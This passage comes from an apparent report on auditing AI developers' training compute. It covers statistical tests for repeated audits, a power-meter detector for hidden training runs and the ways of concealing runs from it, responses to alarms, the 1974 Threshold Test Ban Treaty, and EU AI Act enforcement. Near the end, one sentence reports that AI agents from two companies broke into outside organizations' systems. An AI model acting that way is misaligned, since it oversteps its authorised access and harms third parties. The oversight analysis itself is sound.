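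Over a year of quarterly audits at four sites, the undetectable budget is 6.2 percent of all compute, or 3.0×10^26 FLOP, if the audits share a systematic error. Calibrating each site independently reduces it to 3.6 percent, or 1.7×10^26 FLOP.

To test a combined figure, the auditor has to know which work belongs to the same developer. This is easy if the developer owns the sites, but harder if it rents chips from several cloud companies under different names. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using coded identifiers instead of names. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, which should keep the number of reports manageable. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on who receives the reports.

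## Testing repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

Frequent audits give earlier warning, but each one is also another chance to accuse an honest developer. With a tolerance of 1.65σ, that chance is 5 percent per audit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N audits is:

1 − 0.95^N

The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 19 percent with four quarterly audits and 74 percent with 26 audits, one for each two-weekly report. At the example facility, the quarterly figure is lower, about 16 percent, because the systematic error concentrates the false alarms on fewer developers.

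Adding the audits together doesn't solve the problem if the auditor tests the running total after every audit with a tolerance meant for a single test. An honest developer is then certain to exceed the tolerance eventually, even if all the error is random. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

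### Dividing the allowance

The simplest remedy is to choose a false-alarm probability for the whole period, divide it by the number of audits, and set each audit's tolerance to match its share. If the probability is 5 percent for a year with four audits, each audit gets 1.25 percent, which means a tolerance of 2.24σ. This works even if the audits' errors are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

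Limiting false alarms across repeated audits makes each audit moderately less sensitive. At the example facility, the smallest diversion that one quarter's audit catches 95 percent of the time rises from 3.0×10^25 to 3.5×10^25 FLOP. If the 5 percent false-alarm limit has to cover ten years, or 40 audits, it rises to 4.2×10^25 FLOP.

If the audits have no end date, the auditor can give each one a smaller share of the false-alarm allowance than the last, for example a half for the first audit, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third, and 1/(n(n + 1)) for the nth. These shares never add up to more than the whole allowance. However, the tolerance keeps rising and reaches about 4σ by the fortieth audit, so later audits are worse at catching violations.

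The auditor also has to count the tests correctly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried a simple detector that searched a power reading for a regular rhythm at many frequencies. They divided the false-alarm allowance by the number of frequencies they assumed were independent. False alarms were still about four to six times as common as intended, because the detector's readings varied on a finer scale than the correction allowed for. They set the threshold by simulation instead.

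Dividing the allowance has a bigger weakness, which is that the auditor still judges each audit alone and can overlook small gaps that recur.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

Page's test keeps a running score that rises when gaps are large and falls when they are small, but never drops below zero. Let y be the unexplained compute in one audit divided by σ. After each audit, the auditor updates the score P:

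new P = max(old P + y − k, 0)

The alarm goes off when P exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is the amount of unexplained compute, in units of σ, that the test allows in each audit. It is usually half the size of the diversion the auditor wants to catch. Raising h reduces false alarms but slows detection.

To catch a diversion of 1σ (9×10^24 FLOP) per quarter at the example facility, the auditor sets k to 0.5. If all the error is random, an h of about 2.65 gives an honest developer one false alarm every 80 quarters (20 years) on average, which Burr and colleagues treat as equivalent to the usual 5 percent a year. The next table applies the test to an invented series of audits.

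| Quarter | Unexplained compute (FLOP) | y | y − 0.5 | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6×10^25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −1.4×10^25 | −1.56 | −2.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2×10^25 | 0.22 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.7×10^25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 1.4×10^25 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 2.89 (alarm) |

No single quarter exceeds the original tolerance of 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The seven-quarter total, 3.8×10^25, is also just under the 5 percent tolerance for that total, 3.9×10^25, because the large negative error in the second quarter cancels part of the later gaps. Page's test discards that error when it resets the score to zero. The score also gives a rough indication of when a diversion may have begun. It was last at zero in the third quarter, and the average gap since then is 1.1×10^25 FLOP per quarter.

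The test is much faster than separate tests at finding small, lasting changes. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, compares a cumulative-sum test with one that checks whether each reading is more than 3σ from normal. After a lasting shift of 1σ, the cumulative-sum test takes about 10 readings on average to raise the alarm, while the separate tests take 44. For a shift of 3σ, the separate tests are slightly faster, taking 2.0 readings instead of 2.6. The cumulative-sum test also raises fewer false alarms, one in 465 readings against one in 370. Factories often run both tests together. Shoman mentions a similar arrangement for nuclear plants, in which inspectors run two Page's tests on the same figures, with a small k for gradual losses and a large k for sudden ones.

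Page's test also narrows a loophole in yearly decisions. In an example by Burr and colleagues, a yearly test detects a loss of 3.3σ 95 percent of the time if it all falls within one year. If someone spreads the same loss evenly from month 7 to month 18, each year's test covers only half of it and has an even chance of missing it, so the chance of detection falls to 75 percent. Page's test on monthly figures detects this loss about 79 percent of the time, and combining it with the yearly test raises that to 88 percent. If a loss half as large occurs in a single month, the yearly test detects it 50 percent of the time and Page's test about 96 percent.

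Inspectors usually find h by simulation. In *Exercise 4*, a Sandia National Laboratories tutorial for nuclear accounting software, the user simulates many honest years and finds the threshold that Page's score exceeds in 5 percent of them. The user then simulates years with a theft and counts the years in which the score exceeds that threshold. In the tutorial's example, the test detects a sudden theft in 50 to 60 percent of years. The illustrations use 300 simulated years, so only about 15 honest ones determine the threshold. The true false-alarm probability could easily be 4 or 6 percent, so a regulator would want many more simulations.

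Page's test limits how often false alarms occur, but it does not stop them accumulating. If an honest developer faces one false alarm every 20 years on average, it has about a 40 percent chance of at least one within ten years. A regime with 20 honest developers would average one false alarm a year.

### Why nuclear accountants transform the figures first

The thresholds for Page's test assume that each figure is independent of the ones before it. Successive values of material unaccounted for (MUF) are not independent, because consecutive balances share a stock measurement and a calibration error can last for several periods.

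Nuclear accountants therefore convert MUF into a new series called SITMUF, for "standardized independent transformed MUF". For each new balance, they take these steps:

1. Predict the balance from all the earlier ones, using what they know about how the errors are related.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual balance.
3. Divide the remainder by its standard deviation.

The result contains only what is new in each balance. If the error model is right, an honest plant's SITMUF values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shoman explains that the alarm threshold then depends only on the number of balances, so inspectors don't need a different one for every plant. In matrix form, the accountant finds a lower-triangular matrix C for which C × Cᵀ = Σ, where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the balances. The SITMUF series is then C⁻¹ times the MUF series.

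An auditor could do the same for compute. At the example facility, the systematic error gives the unexplained compute in any two quarters a correlation of 0.36 (1.8² divided by 3.0²). Suppose unexplained compute is 1.5×10^25 FLOP in each of the first two quarters. The first figure is 1.67σ. From it, the auditor predicts 5.4×10^24 FLOP (0.36 × 1.5×10^25) for the second quarter, which leaves 9.6×10^24 FLOP. The standard deviation of this remainder is 8.4×10^24 FLOP, so the second figure counts as only 1.14σ. The second high reading is weaker evidence than the first because a faulty meter could have raised both.

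The transformation makes a steady diversion harder to detect, because the diversion looks like a systematic error and the prediction gradually absorbs it. If the developer diverts 9×10^24 FLOP every quarter from the first audit on, the first transformed figure rises by 1, but the fifth rises by only about 0.36. That is less than the 0.5 that Page's test subtracts from each figure, so the score stops building up. If the same diversion starts after 12 quarters without any, the first affected figure rises by 1.2, because the auditor by then has a good estimate of the systematic error. Page's test on transformed figures is therefore good at catching changes, but a test on the total is still better at catching a diversion that has been constant since the first audit.

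### Anytime-valid tests

Anytime-valid tests let the auditor check for an alarm after every audit, for as long as the audits continue, while limiting the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as a betting game. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the developer is cheating, at odds that would be fair if the developer were honest. The steps are:

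1. Before each audit, choose a bet using only earlier results.
2. After the audit, calculate the factor by which the bet multiplies the money. This factor is called an e-value.
3. Multiply the money by the e-value.
4. Raise the alarm if the money has reached 1/α, where α is the allowed false-alarm probability. For 5 percent, this is 20 units.

The guarantee comes from a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it, the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Likewise, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20.

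The audits don't have to be independent, as long as the expected e-value for an honest developer, given everything that came before, is at most 1 (*Betting on Bets*, 2026). An auditor whose figures share a systematic error can meet this condition by betting on the transformed series.

If the auditor suspects a diversion of M, the bet that makes the money grow fastest is the likelihood ratio from the single-audit test. With M equal to 9×10^24 FLOP, or 1σ, the e-value is exp(y − 0.5). Applied to the seven quarters that set off Page's test, it gives:

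| Quarter | y | e-value | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | −1.56 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 2.87 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.22 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The auditor has only doubled the money, far short of the 20 units needed for an alarm. If the gap stayed at 1.1×10^25 FLOP, the alarm would come in quarter 11, a year after the alarm from Page's test. With these settings, Page's score is the logarithm of the money, except that Page's test tops the money back up to one unit whenever it falls below that. The top-ups make Page's test faster when a diversion starts late, but they also ensure that an honest developer will eventually set it off.

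A single test on the total is more likely to catch a diversion than an anytime-valid test if the auditor can wait until a fixed date. Suppose the developer diverts 1σ every quarter from the start, and all the error is random. A single test on the total after 11 quarters catches this 95 percent of the time. By then, the anytime-valid test has caught it a little over 80 percent of the time, though its alarms come after about seven quarters on average.

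The alarm level of 1/α is also slightly too cautious, because the money usually jumps past it instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an example of a nominal 5 percent test whose real false-alarm probability is 3.2 percent. An auditor who commits to an end date can use a lower alarm level and stay within 5 percent, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that date.

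In the 1980s, nuclear accountants considered an older method related to these. Emeigh, Kern and Goldman (1985), in *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences*, simulated both Page's test and "power-one" tests on a hypothetical uranium conversion process. A power-one test is certain, given enough time, to detect a violation of the kind it targets.

#### When more audits do not help

That certainty depends on each audit providing some evidence on average. If the auditor bets on a diversion of M and the developer really diverts D, the logarithm of the money changes in each audit by an average of:

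(M × D − M²/2) / σ²

This is positive only if D is more than half of M. An auditor who bets on 9×10^24 FLOP per quarter will tend to lose money against a developer who diverts 4×10^24, and continuing the test for another ten years makes an alarm less likely. Betting on 4×10^24 avoids this, but the auditor's money would typically take about 30 quarters to reach 20 units.

The auditor can also split the initial money between several bets and add up the winnings. Ramdas and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds as long as the auditor chooses the split without looking at the data. With four equal bets, the best one has to grow 80-fold to trigger the alarm by itself.

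Honest error that does not average zero has the same effect on the money as a diversion. Suppose the auditor of the example facility ignores the systematic error and bets on 9×10^24 FLOP as if all the error were random. About one honest developer in five has a systematic error above 4.5×10^24 FLOP, half the size of the bet. For these developers, the money grows without limit and eventually triggers a false alarm. The limit on false alarms therefore holds only if the auditor's model of honest error is right, and a small mistake in the model matters more the longer the audits continue.

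### A day of readings from a data center's power meter

The study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham shows how this works for a detector that runs hundreds of tests a day. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The team's main detector divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and looks for a strong rhythm that lasts or drifts slowly. It needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

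Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated five-minute windows without a large training run would exceed it. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of windows with training. They then tested eight ways of concealing it. Most made little difference, but the most effective one reduced detection to about 27 percent of those windows. In a small experiment, that method also required 93 percent more compute to train a model to the same standard.

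A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window is far too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest facility would have about three false alarms a day and a 94 percent chance of at least one. The team combined the windows with an anytime-valid test:

1. Compare the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows, and calculate p, roughly the share that score at least as high.
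2. Convert p into an e-value, 1/(2√p).
3. Multiply the e-values, and raise the alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, for a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent per run.

A window adds to the evidence only if it scores higher than three quarters of honest windows. At an honest facility, the product of the e-values typically shrinks about tenfold every hour. If a window scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones, its e-value is about 35, so two such windows in a row can set off the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the target.

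The team applied the test to 200 simulated training runs that used the most effective concealment. It caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For 25 of the runs, the e-values did not grow on average, so this test would never catch them.

Detection rates varied so much between runs that the average of 27 percent makes hidden runs look easier to find than they are. The detector caught some runs in most windows and others in only 1 to 7 percent. For 15 runs the rate was 2 percent or less, hardly above the 1 percent for honest windows. The windows of one run are not independent, because the run's rhythm and the other work at the facility stay the same all day. When the detector rarely catches a run, watching it for longer therefore mostly repeats the same weak evidence. If every window of every run instead had a 27 percent chance of detection,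 about 78 windows would exceed the threshold each day, compared with three at an honest facility, and no run could stay hidden for long.

A different bet could catch some of these runs. Suppose the detector flags 2 percent of a run's windows, and the auditor bets on exactly that rate instead of the 1 percent assumed for honest facilities. Each window then provides a little evidence on average, and the product would typically reach 1,000 in about six days. But if the true rate at an honest facility were 2 percent, the auditor would flag it just as quickly, so evidence this weak is useful only if the auditor knows the honest rate very accurately.

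### Simulated data and innocent loads

All the power readings in the study came from a computer model. The training part of the model relies on published measurements of data centers and chips. The inference part has weaker support, because the team built it from descriptions of how inference systems work and did not check it against real readings. The results are good evidence that the method can work in principle, but the false-alarm rate at a real facility could be very different.

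The detector also responds to any regular rhythm. The team tested several methods of telling training from inference on loads that don't train a model, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, customer requests arriving at regular intervals, and a cycle in the equipment that controls a chip's power. Every method classified at least 97 percent of these readings as training. Combining windows makes this mistake worse, because a non-training load that runs all day adds new apparent evidence of training every five minutes. Even if every window only scored level with the top 20 percent of honest scores, the load would set off the alarm in about five hours.

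A facility may also have permission to run small training jobs. The detector would pick up their rhythm too, and power readings are a poor measure of how much computation a job involves. The method is therefore better suited to checking compliance with a ban on training than with a limit on its size.

Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from a facility's own readings, taken when no training is running. Those readings should cover several weeks, because the guarantee assumes that windows without training are independent of one another, and a harmless recurring pattern could last that long.

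## What should follow an alarm

In the regime with 80 audits a year and one real violation, about four alarms in five come from honest developers, so an alarm is a good reason to look again but weak evidence of guilt.

### A second check

Suppose the auditor follows each alarm with a second check that has the same 5 percent false-alarm probability and 95 percent detection probability. If the two checks have independent errors, the chance that both give an alarm is:

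honest developer: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

violation: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 percent

With 80 audits a year, about one false alarm every five years remains after the second check, and 82 percent of the remaining alarms are real. The auditor could also get a false alarm rate of 0.25 percent with a single check by raising the tolerance to 2.8σ, but the audit of the example facility would then catch a diversion of 3×10^25 FLOP only about 70 percent of the time.

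Doing both checks in every audit and averaging the results would raise detection to 97 percent at the same false-alarm probability. Doing the second check only after an alarm takes less work, since only about one honest audit in twenty then needs it.

All this depends on the second check's errors being independent of the first's. If the auditor repeats the measurement with the same meters and energy conversion, the systematic error that helped set off the first alarm will still be there.

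| Errors of the two checks | Honest developer fails both | Violation fails both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 90% |
| Same systematic error, new random error (example facility) | 0.85% | 91% |
| Identical | 5% | 95% |

The rate averages 0.85 percent but differs greatly between developers. An honest developer fails both checks in about 8 percent of quarters if the meters at its facility overstate compute by 3.6 percent, which is twice the standard deviation of the systematic error.

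The second check should use a different method from the first, such as timed re-runs instead of power readings. It should also examine how the developer calculated the declared compute. If the developer used the 6ND shortcut and left out 6 percent of its operations, more accurate measurements will only confirm the gap between declared and measured compute.

### Five responses and what they cost

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in rough order of severity. The table adds what each would cost an honest developer.

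| Response | What it involves | Cost to an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The auditor asks for an explanation | Staff time |
| Focused investigation | More random checks, interviews and tests at the suspicious site | Staff time, and chips for re-runs |
| More intrusive access | Tests reveal more than a yes or no, and more people see the records | Trade secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The developer turns off some or all of its chips | Lost computing time |
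| Partial penalty | The regime applies part of a penalty, or applies it with some probability | A penalty for something it did not do |

Baker and colleagues point to the standing commissions of experts that some arms control treaties have used to clarify and settle ambiguities. A focused investigation is similar to the IAEA having a nuclear plant take a new physical inventory after some ambiguous findings. Intrusive access can end with the auditor reading the developer's code, which defeats the purpose of a confidential system.

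A pause is much more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, turning off the example facility would cost about $4.8 million a day. Pausing after a quarterly audit would also achieve little, because the suspicious work may have finished weeks earlier. A pause makes more sense when a continuous monitor raises the alarm and the work may still be running.

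Partial penalties are meant for a developer who commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. Suppose the full penalty is $3 billion, and the regime charges a tenth of it whenever two independent checks fail and nobody can explain why. An honest developer would pay an average of $3 million a year, while one who diverted 10^25 FLOP every quarter would pay over $100 million. That ratio is reasonable, but using partial penalties means accepting that an innocent company will occasionally be fined, so they should come last.

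A developer might also refuse to cooperate with an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could make refusal a violation in itself.

#### Cheap follow-up and a lower first tolerance

If an alarm only leads to questions, the auditor can accept more alarms. With a prior of 1 percent and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected-cost formula gives a best tolerance of 1.5×10^25 FLOP at the example facility. If false alarms become a tenth as bad, the best tolerance falls to about 9×10^24 FLOP.

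The next table shows the effect on detection. It assumes that a focused investigation halves σ by recalibrating the meters and re-running many more jobs, that its errors are independent of those in the first check, and that its own false-alarm probability is 1 percent.

| First tolerance (FLOP) | Honest quarters that lead to an inquiry | Honest quarters that end in a false finding | Diversions of 2×10^25 FLOP caught |
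|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10^25 | 5% | 0.05% | 71% |
| 1.2×10^25 | 10% | 0.1% | 81% |
| 7.6×10^24 | 20% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 4.7×10^24 | 30% | 0.3% | 94% |

Halving the first tolerance raises detection from 71 to 90 percent, and false findings remain very rare. But with 20 facilities, the number of inquiries into quarters with no violation rises from about four a year to sixteen. The auditor needs enough staff to handle them, and the inquiries have to stay routine. If newspapers report each one as a suspected violation, false alarms again do serious harm and the low tolerance no longer makes sense.

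Developers should bear some of the cost of following up an alarm. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of a focused investigation gives developers a reason to keep careful records.

### Deceit, fault or bad software

A mismatch looks much the same whatever caused it. Cankaya mentions three possible causes: an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. In the last of these, the auditor may be at fault.

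Cankaya calls for testing the system beforehand to list its typical false positives. He also wants the two sides to agree on a procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open and asks readers what it could borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

A developer that cheats can use a catalogue of false positives as a list of excuses. The auditor can't keep the catalogue secret, because the developer has to agree to it. A cheating developer could make a diversion of compute look like a known fault, or cause the fault deliberately. Every real violation that the auditor excuses as a false alarm also weakens deterrence.

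The catalogue is harder to exploit if it also records how often each fault occurs and what evidence it leaves. For memory errors, Baker and colleagues cite studies that found rates of up to about one or up to about thirty per billion hours of a device's operation. Suppose the auditor re-runs 59 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each in a quarter, and each chip counts as one device. Even at the higher rate, the chance that a memory error affected any of the original runs is less than 0.2 percent. A developer who blames memory errors for two failed jobs in one quarter is describing an event that should happen less than twice in a million quarters.

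A patient cheat could still use each excuse about as often as honest developers do. To limit this, the auditor could excuse a gap only when someone has found the fault and corrected the figure. Uncorrected gaps would stay in the running total and add up, even if the developer had an excuse for each one.

Some cases will probably remain unclear under any procedure, so the regime needs a rule for those too. A nuclear treaty from the 1970s had such a rule.

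### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The American side then raised its proposal to 150 because the defense secretary insisted. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits, so measurement had little to do with the choice.

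Weapon designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation (text in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists). Either side could still ask for consultations about these breaches. The United States added that it would review each one to check that it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

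Neither side defined "slight", and the American omission was deliberate. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that the American ambassador should not commit to any permissible size of breach. He also confirmed that the United States would test weapons with design yields right up to 150 kilotons.

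#### Biased estimates and charges of cheating

The understanding covered explosions that turned out larger than planned, but not errors in the other side's measurements, which were much bigger. American seismologists used distant earthquake stations to estimate the size of Soviet tests, with an uncertainty they called a factor of two. If a test was really 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. This corresponds to a σ of about 35 percent, compared with 3 percent at the example facility.

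The estimates also had a large systematic error. The Americans had worked out their formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. The Americans had seen the same effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

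From 1976, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting for the bias, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. If the bias doubled the estimates, for example, correcting half of it on the logarithmic scale that seismologists use would leave them 41 percent too high. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then be estimated, on average, at 212 kilotons.

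Van der Vink and Paine, who were critical of American policy, blame this half-correction for the charges of "likely" Soviet violations that the US government made repeatedly until 1990. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also attribute the charges to a failure to allow properly for differences between the sites. The Reagan administration took the uncertainty as a reason not to ratify the treaty unless the Soviets accepted better verification, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes.

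The best neutral assessment is probably the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates were within the range that random error would produce if both countries had complied. Even if the estimates had been exactly right, ten tests in over a decade is less than one a year, which would have fit the 1974 understanding if the breaches were slight and unintended.

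In effect, the accusers had set the tolerance for measurement error at zero. A country that tested at exactly 150 kilotons would then set off an alarm half the time. The formulas for a single audit give more sensible levels, applied here to the logarithm of the yield:

| Uncertainty | Estimate that sets off an alarm, with 5% false alarms at the limit | Smallest test caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
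| Factor of 2 | 268 kilotons | 480 kilotons |
| Factor of 1.3 | 187 kilotons | 233 kilotons |

An uncertainty factor of 1.3 was realistic. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that combining three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, would reduce the random uncertainty to a factor of 1.5, but that bias would remain until someone calibrated the test site. If the site was also calibrated, it thought seismologists could measure Soviet tests about as accurately as those in Nevada, where they already achieved a factor of 1.3.

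#### The on-site measurements

President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. They estimate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens. The administration expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, but Van der Vink and Paine note that misjudging the distance to the bomb by one meter can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

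In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch CORRTEX being used to measure the yield of an American nuclear test. According to press reports, the measurements were between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. American officials said the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140. The officials were probably right, since an excess of 3 to 9 percent is well within CORRTEX's margin of error, but Soviet tests had not received the same benefit of the doubt.

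In its February 1990 report to Congress, the administration no longer called the Soviet violations likely. That June the two governments agreed on new rules, which provided for on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those planned above 35. The rules took effect in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

#### What carries over to compute

The clearest lesson for compute is that the two sides should run calibration jobs before the first audit that counts. The original treaty provided for an exchange of data on past tests that would have reduced the bias, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted the measurements, so the exchange did not happen until 1988.

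The panel's half-correction made honest behavior look like cheating. Assuming peak efficiency in a compute audit would do the same. It is better to use the most likely value and put the caution into the tolerance, where everyone can see how large it is.

The rules could also allow occasional slight breaches, if they set a maximum size for them. For example, the first alarm in any year could lead only to consultation, and a second to a formal investigation. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability per quarter, an honest developer at the example facility would face an investigation in about 3 percent of years. A developer that diverted 1.5×10^25 FLOP every quarter would face one in 63 percent of years. A test on the year's total would perform slightly better, but this rule is easier to explain and leads to consultation sooner.

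It also matters who decides. Van der Vink and Paine complain that the institutions judging whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. A compute auditor that depends on developers for its income might have the opposite interest and excuse too much.

Other parts of the case fit compute less well. Analysts had over 200 tests, enough to compare the whole distribution of estimates with what honest testing would produce, while four audits a year give far less data. A developer can also manipulate the measurement by changing how much energy its work uses, but a country can't easily do the same for a large explosion at a known site. Compute is easier in one respect, because an auditor can re-run a job but nobody can repeat an explosion.

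The stakes may differ too. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of two because they thought a single oversized test would bring little military advantage, but a secret training run could produce a model that its developer keeps and uses for years.

Governments will still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. He calls both numbers political judgments. For a US–Chinese agreement on training compute, Daley suggests a joint technical body that could request access to a site when the evidence looks suspicious. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow from one. He also warns that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable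 secrets. That is a reason to reserve the more intrusive responses for alarms that a second check has confirmed.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can already use several of these responses. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission can also order a model's withdrawal or recall in extreme cases.

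The Commission has begun with the mildest of these steps, requests for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as September 1 and says more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright.

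The European Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear whether any of the Commission's requests also covered compute figures.

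If the Commission doubted a developer's reported training compute, it could start by asking for the assumptions behind the estimate, which its guidelines already require developers to document. It would then need a rule for how large a discrepancy justifies going further.

The maximum fine would deter some violations but not the most profitable ones. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum of 3 percent is €1.5 billion. By the deterrence inequality, that is enough to deter a violation worth €1 billion if the detection probability is above 40 percent. For a violation worth €20 billion, the detection probability would have to be above 93 percent. Losing access to the European market could cost such a company far more than the fine.
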